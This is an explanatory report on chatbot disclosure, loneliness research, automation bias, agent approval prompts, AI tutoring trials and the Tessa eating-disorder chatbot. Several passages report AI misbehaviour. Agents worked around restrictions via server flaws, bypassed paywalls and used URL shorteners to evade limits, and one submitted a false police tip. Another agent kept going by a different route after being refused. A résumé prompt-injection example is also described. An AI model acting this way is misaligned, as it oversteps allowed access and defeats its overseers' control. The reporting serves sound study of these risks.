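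In the rated sample, the share of conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, including within the riskiest subjects. Possible causes include new models, changes in who gives ratings, and changes in how willing people are to discuss personal problems.

### Why people confide in a chatbot

An open chat works better the more a person tells it, while a form collects only the information its designer needs. Someone who wants advice about a quarrel has to describe what happened, often including private facts about the other person. Follow-up questions from the model improve medical answers, but they can also lead people to reveal things they had not planned to mention.

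A chatbot seems less likely than a friend to judge or gossip. In a survey by the Christian youth organisation Young Life across 11 countries, more than a third of adolescents and young adults said they had an AI companion. Most of them found the companion easier to confide in than some friends or relatives, according to Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026).

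People confide in chatbots even when they don't trust the company behind them. *En France, 60% des utilisateurs de chatbots partagent leurs confidences* (Belfiore, 2026) reports a survey in which 60% of French chatbot users shared confidences with AI, even though distrust of AI companies persisted. Proton, which ran the survey, sells privacy software and so has an interest in the subject. Still, the finding suggests that a privacy warning alone may do little to limit disclosure.

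The format of open chat also encourages people to treat the model as a person, even if they don't believe the software is conscious. The model writes as "I", takes turns, refers to earlier remarks and responds to feelings with sympathetic words. Products with memory can bring up a user's job interview a week later.

In cases of severe attachment, Sharma and colleagues found users who gave the AI a name and an anniversary date, and kept files of shared memories so they could restore the same character in a new chat. In more than half of these cases, the user described the relationship as real, not role-play. Across all conversations with moderate or severe attachment, users most often treated the AI as a substitute therapist, though treating it as a romantic partner was also common. The great majority were attached to the AI itself rather than to a character they had invented, so an operator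 can't rule out attachment just by leaving characters out of a general assistant.

Other users treated the model as an authority, most often as an expert or mentor, but some called it "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions. Most people with moderate or severe reliance still had some human support, but about a quarter had lost or rejected it.

How human-like a chatbot seems to each user may help explain why similar use affects people differently. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people either to chat with a companion bot or to play word games for ten minutes a day over three weeks. The chatbot had no significant overall effect on their social health or relationships. But people who wanted more social connection tended to see the bot as more human-like, and people who saw it that way reported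 a greater effect on their relationships. These links are correlations, because the study did not assign how human-like the bot seemed to each person.

### Young people and AI companions

Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, as Gault (2026) reports in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*. A third had used AI as a companion, 68% had asked it for advice and 82% had used it to look up information.

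People who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness than those who didn't. The study could not determine whether loneliness led people to AI, AI affected their social lives, or something else explained the link. Companion use was also more common among young people who had online-only friends, so the two groups differed in more than their use of AI.

About 93% of respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship, so most were not isolated. In most countries, young people with an AI companion were more likely to rate the relationship as medium quality than as high or low. Ratings varied widely between countries, with almost half of the Australians with AI friends giving a high rating, compared with 12% of those in Poland.

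Circumstances outside the chat may affect wellbeing more than the technology does. *New youth study points beyond phones in New York’s mental health debate* (2026) reports that, in the same survey, wellbeing was more strongly linked to safety at home, household finances and supportive relationships than to online habits. A lonely teenager with an AI companion may have several problems that began before they started using it.

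### Reverse causation and relief

Following the same people over time can show whether loneliness or chatbot use tends to come first. A study in *Psychological Science* surveyed more than 2,000 people once a quarter for a year, according to 404 Media. Lonelier people were more likely to turn to chatbots for company, and this use may in turn have made them lonelier (Hedrih, 2026). Because participants chose how much to use chatbots, the study can't rule out other events that affected both use and loneliness.

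Other experiments have found clear short-term benefits. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues had people talk to chatbots that had been given different instructions. An unhelpful bot made no difference to loneliness, and a helpful but unemotional one reduced it slightly. Talking to a friendly, empathetic bot for 15 minutes reduced loneliness significantly, about as much as talking to another person did. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the benefit appeared again when people had such a conversation every day for a week.

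This is compatible with the French trial because relief after a conversation and loneliness at the end of a month are different outcomes. A person can feel better every evening while seeing less of her friends. The chatbots also differed, since De Freitas and colleagues designed theirs to be empathetic, while the French participants picked their own tools and talked about their own problems.

In a two-week trial at the University of British Columbia (UBC), 296 first-semester students either texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with a supportive AI "friend", or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that only those who texted another student became less lonely. The chatbot eased negative moods but did no more for loneliness than the journal. It didn't make the students lonelier, so it's possible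 that the harm in the French trial came partly from a month of dwelling on personal matters.

Older people may have more to gain. Osmonbekov mentions a pilot programme in New York in which nearly 1,000 older adults used an AI chatbot and reported less loneliness. She describes no comparison group, so other changes in their lives could explain the improvement. Still, the benefit probably depends on what the chatbot replaces. A housebound person who would otherwise have spoken to nobody that day gives up much less than a student who misses a chance at friendship by chatting with it instead of texting a classmate.

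## What goes wrong when people only review or approve the output

Many deployments of generative models involve no conversation. Software gives the model a letter, a job application or a goal, and a person sees only the result, such as a drafted note, a ranked list of applicants or a proposed action. These fixed steps prevent most of the problems of long chats, but they also turn the person into a reviewer, who often has less information about the case than the model was given and may have only a few seconds to decide.

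### One record's path through a workflow

Suppose the pharmacy chain uses a model to copy prescriptions from doctors' letters into its records. One letter says that a patient takes 10 mg of methotrexate once a week for arthritis. The model has to fill in the medicine, the dose and the frequency, but the designer's menu for frequency offers only "once a day", "twice a day" and "when needed", so the model picks "once a day".

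The software checks that the medicine exists, that the dose is a plausible number and that the frequency is on the menu. The record passes all three checks, and the pharmacist sees a neat note for methotrexate, 10 mg, once a day. Taking methotrexate daily instead of weekly is a well-known and sometimes fatal mistake, so she will probably stop it if she reads the note closely, but she may miss it if this is her two-hundredth note of the day.

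In a chat, the patient could have objected that she takes the tablets on Mondays. The workflow has no step for the model to send a question to the doctor or the patient. The pharmacist could call the doctor, but nothing in the note gives her a reason to, because a completed field looks the same whether the model copied the answer or guessed it.

Once she approves the note, the software sends it to the dispensing system, the label printer and the patient's file. A month later, the refill page lists "methotrexate, once a day" as a current prescription. Even a careful pharmacist who checks the new request against the file will find that they match, because both contain the same mistake. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) describes this hazard for agents in business processes, where a wrong judgment can become part of a chain of execution, evaluation and re-planning.

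### Error rates and catch rates

In a hypothetical workflow, 200 of 10,000 cases (2%) contain errors. Reviewers who catch 60% of the errors miss 80, and reviewers who catch 20% miss 160.

A better model may not help if people respond by checking less. Suppose the error rate across 10,000 outputs falls from 2% to 1%, and the share of errors that reviewers catch drops from 60% to 20% because they see fewer mistakes. The model makes 100 errors instead of 200, but 80 get through, as many as before.

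Poor reviewing makes the model look more accurate in the records. Suppose a model makes 200 errors in 10,000 outputs, an error rate of 2%. If reviewers catch 60% of the errors, they log 120 corrections, and an operator who estimates the error rate from corrections would put it at 1.2%. If they catch only 20%, they log 40, and the estimate falls to 0.4%.

### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias, the tendency to defer too much to automated output, is older than language models. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* cites Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review of research in aviation, medicine and the military, which attributed the bias to how people divide their attention. People were especially likely to skip their own check when they had a lot to think about. Language models may add to the problem because they supply a fluent explanation with each answer.

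*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial run in Pakistan between June and August 2025. The 44 physicians each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Half could consult GPT-4o's normal recommendations, and the other half could consult recommendations with errors that the researchers had inserted in three of the six cases.

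Doctors given the error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). For the top diagnosis alone, the adjusted difference was 18.3 points. These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained an error. If scores in the other three were unaffected, the errors lowered diagnostic reasoning scores by an average of about 28 points in the cases where they appeared.

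Consulting the recommendations was optional, and about 70% of the participants in both groups did so, according to NEJM Clinician, a medical journal's digest of new research. The doctors had an average of more than 12 minutes per case, far longer than most people spend approving a note. The trial was small and used fictitious patients. It had no group without AI, so it shows the damage from bad advice but not whether GPT-4o helped or harmed the doctors overall.

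Citations are a common remedy, since a reviewer can check a claim against its source. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries. Each physician first answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. They then saw an AI assistant's answer to each question with its sources, judged whether each source supported the answer, and could revise their own answers. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. After seeing the assistant's answers, the physicians changed 110 wrong answers to right ones and 23 right answers to wrong ones.

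The citations worked in both directions, as the cases in which the assistant and the doctor disagreed show.

| Situation | Doctor thought a citation supported the assistant | Doctor thought none did |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong at first, assistant right: doctor switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Doctor right at first, assistant wrong: doctor kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

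The doctors had good reason to trust the citations, because the assistant was right on 92.9% of the questions where most raters found a supporting source, compared with 65.8% of the rest. But when a wrong answer came with a convincing source, most of the doctors who had started with the right answer abandoned it. This result comes from only 23 decisions, and the researchers did not assign citation quality at random, so the questions with misleading sources may also have been harder. The doctors also had an advantage over most reviewers, because they had to write down their own answer before seeing the assistant's.

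Explanations don't reliably protect reviewers from bad AI advice either. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations of the advice did not remove the effect.

In hiring, a reviewer can approve biased recommendations even when no single choice looks wrong. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson and colleagues had 528 people pick candidates for 16 occupations, some with advice from a simulated AI whose racial preferences the researchers had set. Without AI, people chose candidates from all groups at equal rates. With a biased AI, they selected the candidates it favoured up to 90% of the time. *BiasLab* (2026) cites this finding to argue that employers should evaluate such models before using them. Because the AI was simulated, the study didn't measure how biased real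 products are. The candidates' résumés were of similar quality, so a manager who approved one shortlist at a time would have found nothing to correct and could have detected the bias only by comparing many shortlists.

### Inputs that do not fit the form

The methotrexate record went wrong because the menu had no option for a weekly dose. Designers build every form around the cases they expect, and some cases will not fit. A clerk who meets one can write in the margin or call a colleague, but a model that must return one of three options will return one even when none is right.

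An option such as "none of these" helps if the model uses it and someone handles the cases it sets aside. But the model may give a definite answer instead, because definite answers are right for most records. An operator who judges the workflow by the share of cases it completes automatically also has a reason to keep exceptions few. In the pharmacy, code could require the model to copy the letter's exact words about frequency into a separate field, so that the pharmacist would see "once a week" next to "once a day".

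Missing information can cause a similar problem. If the doctor's letter omits the dose but the form requires one, the model may fill in the usual dose. The record then looks complete and plausible, and nothing in it shows the pharmacist that the doctor never gave a dose.

### The same error in every case

Human clerks make different mistakes on different days, but a workflow that mishandles one weekly medicine will probably mishandle them all. If 150 of the 10,000 letters prescribe a weekly dose, the faulty menu can produce 150 wrong records, and they will reach every branch of the chain. After seeing the error several times, reviewers may find it harder to recognise because it starts to look like the normal way to write the record.

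A repeated fault is at least much easier to correct than 150 unrelated slips by 50 clerks. Once someone finds the fault, the operator can search for every affected record and correct the menu for everyone.

Organisations that use the same model can also make the same error. In an invented example, five employers each wrongly reject 10% of suitable applicants. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five reject a given suitable applicant is 0.1^5, or one in 100,000. If all five use one model with the same instructions, and it ranks that applicant's résumé the same way each time, the chance is one in ten. Each employer's error rate is 10% in both cases, so none of them would notice the difference.

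Buying models from different suppliers reduces this problem less than one might expect. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Choosing at random among three wrong options would produce a match only a third of the time. More accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. This also makes it less reliable to have a second model check the first, a popular safeguard, because the second may accept errors it would have made itself.

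### Instructions hidden in documents

A workflow may give the model documents that strangers wrote. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker puts text into such a document to change what the model does. The attacker doesn't have to use the product, only to get the document into the model's context. For example, a job applicant could add a sentence to a résumé in white letters on a white background, asking any AI system that reads it to rank the applicant first.

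The attack is possible because the operator's instructions and the applicant's résumé reach the model as one sequence of tokens. Developers train models to give the operator's text priority and to treat the rest as material to work on. This training makes attacks less likely to succeed but, like a system prompt, does not rule them out.

Review is a weak defence against a sentence planted in a résumé, because the recruiter sees a ranking and perhaps a summary, and the sentence appears in neither. Even a recruiter who opens the résumé would not see white text on a white page. In a chat, a strange reply might make the user suspicious, but nobody is watching a workflow that processes résumés overnight.

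If the model can only return a score from 1 to 10, a planted sentence can at most cause a wrong score. An agent with access to the company's email could follow a planted instruction to send other applicants' files to an outside address. The severity of an attack therefore depends more on the tools the model can use than on the documents it reads.

### Whether a fixed format lowers quality

Software that passes a model's answer to another program needs it in a predictable form, usually JSON, a text format that labels each piece of data. A designer can ask for JSON in the prompt or enforce it through constrained decoding. With constrained decoding, the software removes every token that would break the format before choosing the next one, so the output always has the right form.

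Restricting a model's output format could lower quality if the format forbids the most likely continuation. Tam, Wu and colleagues tested this in *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024) by comparing free and format-restricted replies on the same tasks. Restricted replies were significantly worse on reasoning problems, and stricter formats generally lowered performance more. Performance on classification tasks, which ask only for a label, fell less and sometimes improved.

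The order of the fields was part of the explanation. In some outputs the answer came before the reasoning, so the model produced an answer before working through the problem. A designer can fix this by putting the reasoning field first.

Later tests cast doubt on the general claim. In *Say What You Mean* (2024), the company .txt reran the reasoning tasks on one of the models, Llama 3 8B, with equally good prompts for the free and restricted versions. The restricted replies scored slightly higher on all three tasks. The company sells software for constrained decoding, so it had an interest in the result, but its criticism of the original prompts is sound. Geng, Cooper and colleagues also found small gains from constrained decoding when they compared several tools in *JSONSchemaBench* (2025).

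All of these tests used models that are now old. Current reasoning models can work through a problem freely before they start the formatted answer, which should remove most of the original effect. A well-designed format therefore probably reduces accuracy only slightly. But better decoding can't fix a format that leaves out the right answer, as the pharmacy's menu did when it had no option for "once a week".

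### Approval prompts for agents

Agents can take real actions in response to loosely worded requests. A programmer may type "clean up this project", and the agent decides which files to change or delete. Often the only fixed step in the interaction is the approval prompt, where the person allows or refuses an action before the agent takes it.

Users of Anthropic's coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts, according to the company's August 2026 post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. That figure alone doesn't show carelessness, since most of the commands are probably safe, as Anthropic acknowledges. If 99 in 100 were harmless, a perfectly attentive user would approve 99%.

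The developer website Hyrax reports a test, from the same announcement, of people's attention to commands they should refuse. Human testers blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while a classifier, a model that screens each command automatically, blocked 937 of them (89%). People blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Fatigue explains only some of the missed commands. Fresh reviewers missed about 83 in 100 dangerous commands, and tired ones about 95. The high rate among fresh reviewers suggests that people could not tell from the prompt what the command would do. Anthropic had a stake in the comparison because it used these results to justify replacing most prompts with its own classifier. The classifier also let 116 of the dangerous commands through.

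*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that most approval prompts in current products show a raw command on a single line, and calls this the least informative presentation in use. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging people's files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, slightly overlapping with the first group, the prompt was uninformative. For example, a command that runs a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. Since every report concerns damage, the figures can't show how often approval goes wrong.

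Some people approve requests just to make the prompts go away. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) questioned 16 participants, of whom 13 chose "Always Allow" for that reason and only 3 read the prompts carefully. The study then tested a system that remembers the limits a person has set and doesn't ask again within them. It handled 41.9% of the agent's tool calls without a new prompt. Participants gave limited permissions in 46.3% of cases, versus 13.3% with the ordinary design. The sample is very small, but the result suggests that people will set limits if the prompt offers them a useful one.

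Vendors can also reduce the number of permission prompts by confining the agent to a sandbox, an isolated area where it can do little harm. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* cites Anthropic's report that this cut Claude Code's prompts by 84%. The protection then depends on whoever configures the sandbox, and each new capability needs its own configuration, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

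People can supervise an AI closely even when they approve fewer of its actions. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that, in Anthropic's study of millions of interactions, experienced users let Claude Code run for longer without approving each step but interrupted it more often. These users seem to have moved from answering questions to watching the work. Watching stops a harmful action only if they are present and notice it in time.

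A vendor can't safely treat a long record of approvals as a sign of trust. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. Refusing may not work as intended either. One interviewee turned down several requests, but the agent kept going by another approach, and the interviewee could no longer tell whether it respected the boundary.

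### Unintended actions on real websites

Agents have also worked around restrictions when nobody was there to approve their actions. On October 9, 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described four kinds of unintended behaviour by Claude models on real systems. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form it should not have, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used URL shorteners to evade limits in its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies.

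On July 18, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page had a sensitive form, for submitting tips about unsolved murders to the Philadelphia police. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model filled in the form to indicate that it might have information about one of the murders. The site's records showed that the tip was marked as spam. It never reached the police, who learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October, more than eleven weeks later.

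Anthropic attributes most of the behaviours to "persistence", in which Claude can't complete a task as given and works around a restriction when it should stop. The police tip fits this description less well, because a public form has no restriction to work around. The instruction alone seems to have been enough to cause the behaviour. Filling in a form is an obvious example task for a page that has one, and nothing in the task distinguished pages where a false entry is harmless from pages where it isn't. The form's fixed fields gave no protection, since the model could fill them in as easily as a person could.

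Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact. But Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that the company investigated itself and did not publish the number of incidents, the number of transcripts it reviewed or the share of runs affected. Anthropic's report therefore shows that these actions happen, but not how often. The company found most of the cases in a review of transcripts that began in July, after the agents had already acted. It has since switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that new monitoring tools reliably catch such behaviour. The tools blocked every case in the report, but that is a weaker test than blocking cases their developers have never seen.

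### Where review works

Human review can still work well when there are few cases, the errors are visible and the reviewer has time. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, doctors who started with the right answer and saw no support for the assistant's wrong one kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases. *AI Consilium* also describes a 2026 randomized trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved doctors' diagnoses whether it gave the first opinion or the second. But the doctors working with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone, so the trial is better evidence that AI helps doctors than that doctors correct AI.

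Users of coding agents approve 97% of individual prompts, but Hyrax reports that they reject 39% of plans, in which the agent sets out its approach before starting work. Hyrax infers that developers read plans carefully and approve prompts by reflex. Some of those rejections surely reflect taste rather than danger. Still, a person sees far fewer plans than prompts and can understand a plan without decoding a command. A single question about whether to send a murder tip to the police would have been just as easy to judge.

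People often choose tasks they can check. At Argonne National Laboratory, Wagman and colleagues found that employees mostly used generative AI to write structured text and code they could verify. Employees hoped to use it next to extract insights from large collections of text. Checking those insights means reading much of the collection, which is the work they wanted to avoid.

If a proper check takes two minutes, a pharmacist can review 30 notes an hour, so 600 notes a day would take her 20 hours. But time alone isn't enough, since the doctors in Pakistan had 12 minutes per case and still followed plausible errors. The pharmacist also needs to see the doctor's letter, because the mistake about methotrexate is obvious only next to the words "once a week".

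Reviewers may also lose the skills they need to review well. A pharmacist who has approved prepared notes for five years, for example, has had much less practice at reading letters than one who wrote the notes herself. La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (2026), in *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, had a language model write 8,356 risk scenarios for workplace agents, based on descriptions of 2,078 real job tasks. The loss of workers' skills and capacity for oversight was the second-largest category, at 21.3% of the scenarios, after erroneous actions by agents, at 30.6%. It appeared mostly in scenarios where an agent supported a worker rather than replacing one. These percentages are shares of imagined cases, which 45 workers rated as plausible, so they don't measure how often the loss occurs.

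## What happens when structure is added or removed

Workplace reviewers can take years to lose their skills, but schools can check for a similar effect within an hour by letting students practise with a model and then testing them without it. Several school trials have also varied how freely students could use the same model, so they offer some of the best evidence on the effect of structure when the task stays the same.

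However, other things usually change along with structure. A tool with more rules may also contain better information or get more attention from staff, so anyone making a comparison needs to check what else was different.

### The Turkish maths trial

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in PNAS in 2025) reports the best-known of these trials, with nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey. In autumn 2023, about fifty classes in grades 9 to 11 had four 90-minute maths sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised on set problems, and then they took an exam on very similar problems without books or laptops.

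The groups differed only in the practice period. The control group had a textbook and notes. The other two groups also had laptops with GPT-4. One used GPT Base, an ordinary chat, and the other used GPT Tutor, which had the same chat window but gave the model much longer instructions.

| Group | Practice score | Compared with control | Exam score | Compared with control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28.4 | | 32.1 | |
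| GPT Base | 42.1 | +48% | 26.7 | −17% |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | +127% | 31.7 | −1% |

Scores are out of 100. Those in the two GPT rows are the control group's average plus the estimated effect. The 17% loss on the exam is 5.4 points. The tutor group's exam result is statistically indistinguishable from the control group's, but the margin of error runs from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 2.

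The working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, reproduces the instructions for both GPT Base and GPT Tutor. GPT Base was instructed to help with the problem and follow the student's instructions carefully. GPT Tutor was instructed to ask what the student had tried, give as little information as possible at first, and never reveal the full solution.

One problem is to find the line through (−2, 3) that is parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. GPT Base would typically give a solution when asked. GPT Tutor would start by asking what the student knows about the slopes of parallel lines. If the student thought the slope was 2 instead of 2/3, it would point out that the equation wasn't yet in the form that shows the slope.

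Students' most common message to GPT Base was "What is the answer?" All but a small fraction of conversations with it included such a request or a pasted question. Students sent GPT Tutor more messages per problem than GPT Base, and over the four sessions they increasingly tried the problem themselves or asked for help. Both versions let students type anything, so the only structure was in how the model replied.

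The trial doesn't isolate the effect of that structure, because GPT Tutor also had more information. Its instructions contained the correct solution, common mistakes and the teachers' advice on how to respond to them. GPT Base had only the problem. When the researchers asked it each of the 57 practice problems ten times, it was right 51% of the time.

The extra information probably explains most of the tutor's advantage during practice. Bastani and colleagues adjusted for how often GPT Base got each problem wrong, and for a problem it always got right, the estimated practice gain was 36 points with GPT Base and 34 with GPT Tutor.

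The cause of the exam loss is less clear. The researchers attribute it to students copying answers, since GPT Base's logical errors on a practice problem had no detectable effect on the matching exam problem. But GPT Base's arithmetic errors were weakly linked to lower exam scores. On problems where it made no errors, the estimated exam loss was 3.5 points, which could be due to chance. Copying remains the most plausible main cause, though wrong answers may have contributed.

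Students in the GPT Base group did not notice that they had learned less than the control group, and those in the GPT Tutor group wrongly thought they had done better on the exam. Dolan (2026), in *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, notes that the trial covered one subject at one school when chatbots were still a novelty. Current models would get nearly all of these problems right, so copying would now raise practice grades even more and make the lost learning harder for a teacher to spot.

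### Later tutoring trials

Open chat doesn't always harm learning. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), 211 US undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, with or without AI. Students who could use AI scored 7.2 points higher on a test immediately afterwards. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, although that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.068).

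Most of the students who used ChatGPT asked it to explain things. The 9% who used it only to do the work for them handed in essays rated 1.5 standard deviations above the control group's, but their unaided essays a week later were no better than the control group's. This group was very small, and its members chose to use ChatGPT that way, so they may already have differed from the others.

Contractor and Reyes also found six experiments that randomly steered learners towards different uses of the same AI tool. Steering raised later test scores in four of them, by between 0.13 and 0.78 standard deviations. The methods in those four were the Turkish tutor's instructions, written advice, a fixed sequence of prompts and a requirement to take notes. In the other two, a tutor with built-in guidance did no better than ChatGPT, and written advice led learners to paste in questions less often but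 did not raise their exam scores.

The evidence is still limited. In *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026) found strong causal evidence in only 20 of more than 800 papers on AI in schools. They judged tools with teaching guardrails more promising than general-purpose ones.

Some tools make students produce something before they get help. *Chat-Based Support Alone May Not Be Enough* (Chen, Judicke and colleagues, 2026) describes a US university maths course in which 148 students got access to a chatbot that withheld answers and a review tool that commented on proofs they had already written but allowed no conversation. Students with early access to both tools did better on homework but not on exams. Those who used the chatbot more tended to score lower on the next exam, even after accounting for earlier results. Heavier use of the review tool was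 not linked to lower scores. Struggling students used both tools more, so the chatbot may not have caused the lower scores.

Making students work alone first can also reduce the benefit of an AI tutor. *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025) reports an experiment in which 334 university students studied a textbook for 25 minutes. Students who could use an AI tutor throughout scored 0.34 standard deviations above those without one. Students who had to read for ten minutes first scored 0.13 above those without one, which was not a significant difference. The researchers had predicted that the delayed group would do better than the group with access throughout. The gap between the two AI groups was only marginally significant, and the delayed group had ten minutes less with the tutor, so reading first may not be the reason for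 the gap.

*Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) came closest to separating the effects of structure from those of AI, because it varied the two independently. More than 6,000 middle-school pupils in Tennessee used a maths platform with or without an AI tutor that avoided giving answers. Some pupils also had to get three questions in a row right before moving on, so anyone who relied on the AI for one question would get stuck on the next.

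This rule raised the share of pupils who got three in a row by 28.7 percentage points, but it did not by itself clearly improve scores a week later. Pupils with both the rule and the AI tutor scored about 3 points higher on the first exercise they had practised than those with the rule alone, a marginally significant gain. The rule made pupils practise more, and the tutor helped them recover from mistakes.

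A fixed order of problems can be too rigid. In *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Chung, Zhang and colleagues gave 770 high-school students in Taipei a five-month Python course with the same hint-giving chatbot. One group got problems in a fixed order from easy to hard. For the other, software chose each problem's difficulty based on the student's conversations and code. The second group scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a written exam without AI. Neither group chose its own problems, so the gain came from better-fitting structure, not more freedom.

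Live conversation can also work better than prewritten help. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial by Google's LearnLM team and the maths platform Eedi with 165 pupils at five UK schools. Pupils who got a question wrong received either a prewritten hint or a chat with a tutor. After a hint, 65.4% got the question right on the second try, compared with 91.2% after a chat with a human tutor and 93.0% after a chat with the LearnLM model. On the first question of the next topic, the figures were 56.2%, 60.7% and 66.2%.

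Human tutors checked every message from LearnLM before the pupil saw it, and sent 74.4% of them unchanged. The trial therefore shows that a supervised chat can beat a fixed hint, but it provides little evidence about how the same chat would perform without a supervisor.

AI tutors can also succeed with little guidance from their designers. In *StudentBench* (2026), they decided what to teach, planned the lessons and wrote the practice problems for the GRE, a US graduate admissions test. Their students' learning gains were equivalent to those of students with human tutors. The model led these lessons instead of the student, which may be why they avoided the pattern seen with GPT Base.

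Building a chatbot into a course gives students' use of it some structure, but not necessarily enough to protect learning. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, studied 2,379 students at the University of Maryland whose instructors could choose the chatbot's course materials and teaching mode. In comparisons between sections of the same course, access lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations and participation in online course activities by 0.90. About 74% of requests sought information, explanations or solutions, and only 0.7% sought feedback on the student's own work. The comparison group had no chatbot, so the trial can't show whether tighter rules would have prevented these declines.

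### Tessa

In the tutoring trials, researchers knew which version each person was using. The operator of Tessa, a US chatbot for preventing eating disorders, says it did not know the chatbot had changed.

Psychologists at Washington University in St. Louis and their colleagues designed the chatbot Tessa around prewritten replies. Fitzsimmons-Craft, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention*, tested this version with 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder. At three and six months, women who had used it worried less about their weight and shape than women on a waiting list, though the difference was small (about 0.2 standard deviations).

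The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) later offered the chatbot Tessa on its website. In May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, an activist who had had an eating disorder, tried it and published its advice to lose one to two pounds a week, count calories and eat 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day. This advice is dangerous for someone with an eating disorder, and NEDA withdrew Tessa within days.

The chief executive of Cass, the company that ran the software, told NPR that a 2022 upgrade had added a question-and-answer feature that used generative AI (*An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice, raising fears about AI in health*, 2023). He said NEDA's contract covered the change. NEDA's chief executive said Cass had never told the organisation about it and that she would not have approved it.

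The upgrade let Tessa produce sentences that no expert had written or approved. The evidence that this feature produced the diet advice comes from statements by the people involved, not from published system logs. It is consistent with the design of the original, though, whose authors are unlikely to have scripted such advice. The 2022 trial provided no assurance about the upgraded version, even though the name and purpose were unchanged.

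The audience may have changed too. The trial covered women at risk, but anyone could find Tessa on NEDA's website, including people who were already ill. NEDA was also closing its staffed helpline, which left fewer people to notice a bad reply or offer an alternative.

The scripted version also had problems, which Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues (2022) describe in *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders*. Over six months, the team reviewed up to 52,129 comments from 2,409 users. The most common problem was that the chatbot couldn't respond properly to messages its designers had not expected. The team could correct unsuitable replies once it found them, and it added more multiple-choice answers so that fewer messages would fall outside the script.

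### Scripted and generative therapy chatbots

Woebot and Therabot are the best-known examples of the two designs in mental health. Woebot's staff wrote its replies in advance, and software chose among them. Therabot, developed at Dartmouth College, generates its replies with a language model fine-tuned on therapy conversations written by experts.

Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile (2017) tested Woebot on 70 young adults in a trial published in *JMIR Mental Health*. After two weeks, symptoms of depression had fallen more among Woebot users than among people given an e-book about depression. Anxiety fell by similar amounts in both groups.

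*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and colleagues, 2025) compared four weeks of Therabot with a waiting list in 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. Among those with depression, scores on a 27-point scale fell by 6.1 points with Therabot and by 2.6 on the waiting list.

Therabot's effect looks roughly twice as large as Woebot's, but the trials don't show that generative replies work better. Therabot's users had more severe symptoms at the start, used it for longer, and were compared with people on a waiting list who received nothing. A treatment tends to look better when compared with a waiting list than with an active alternative.

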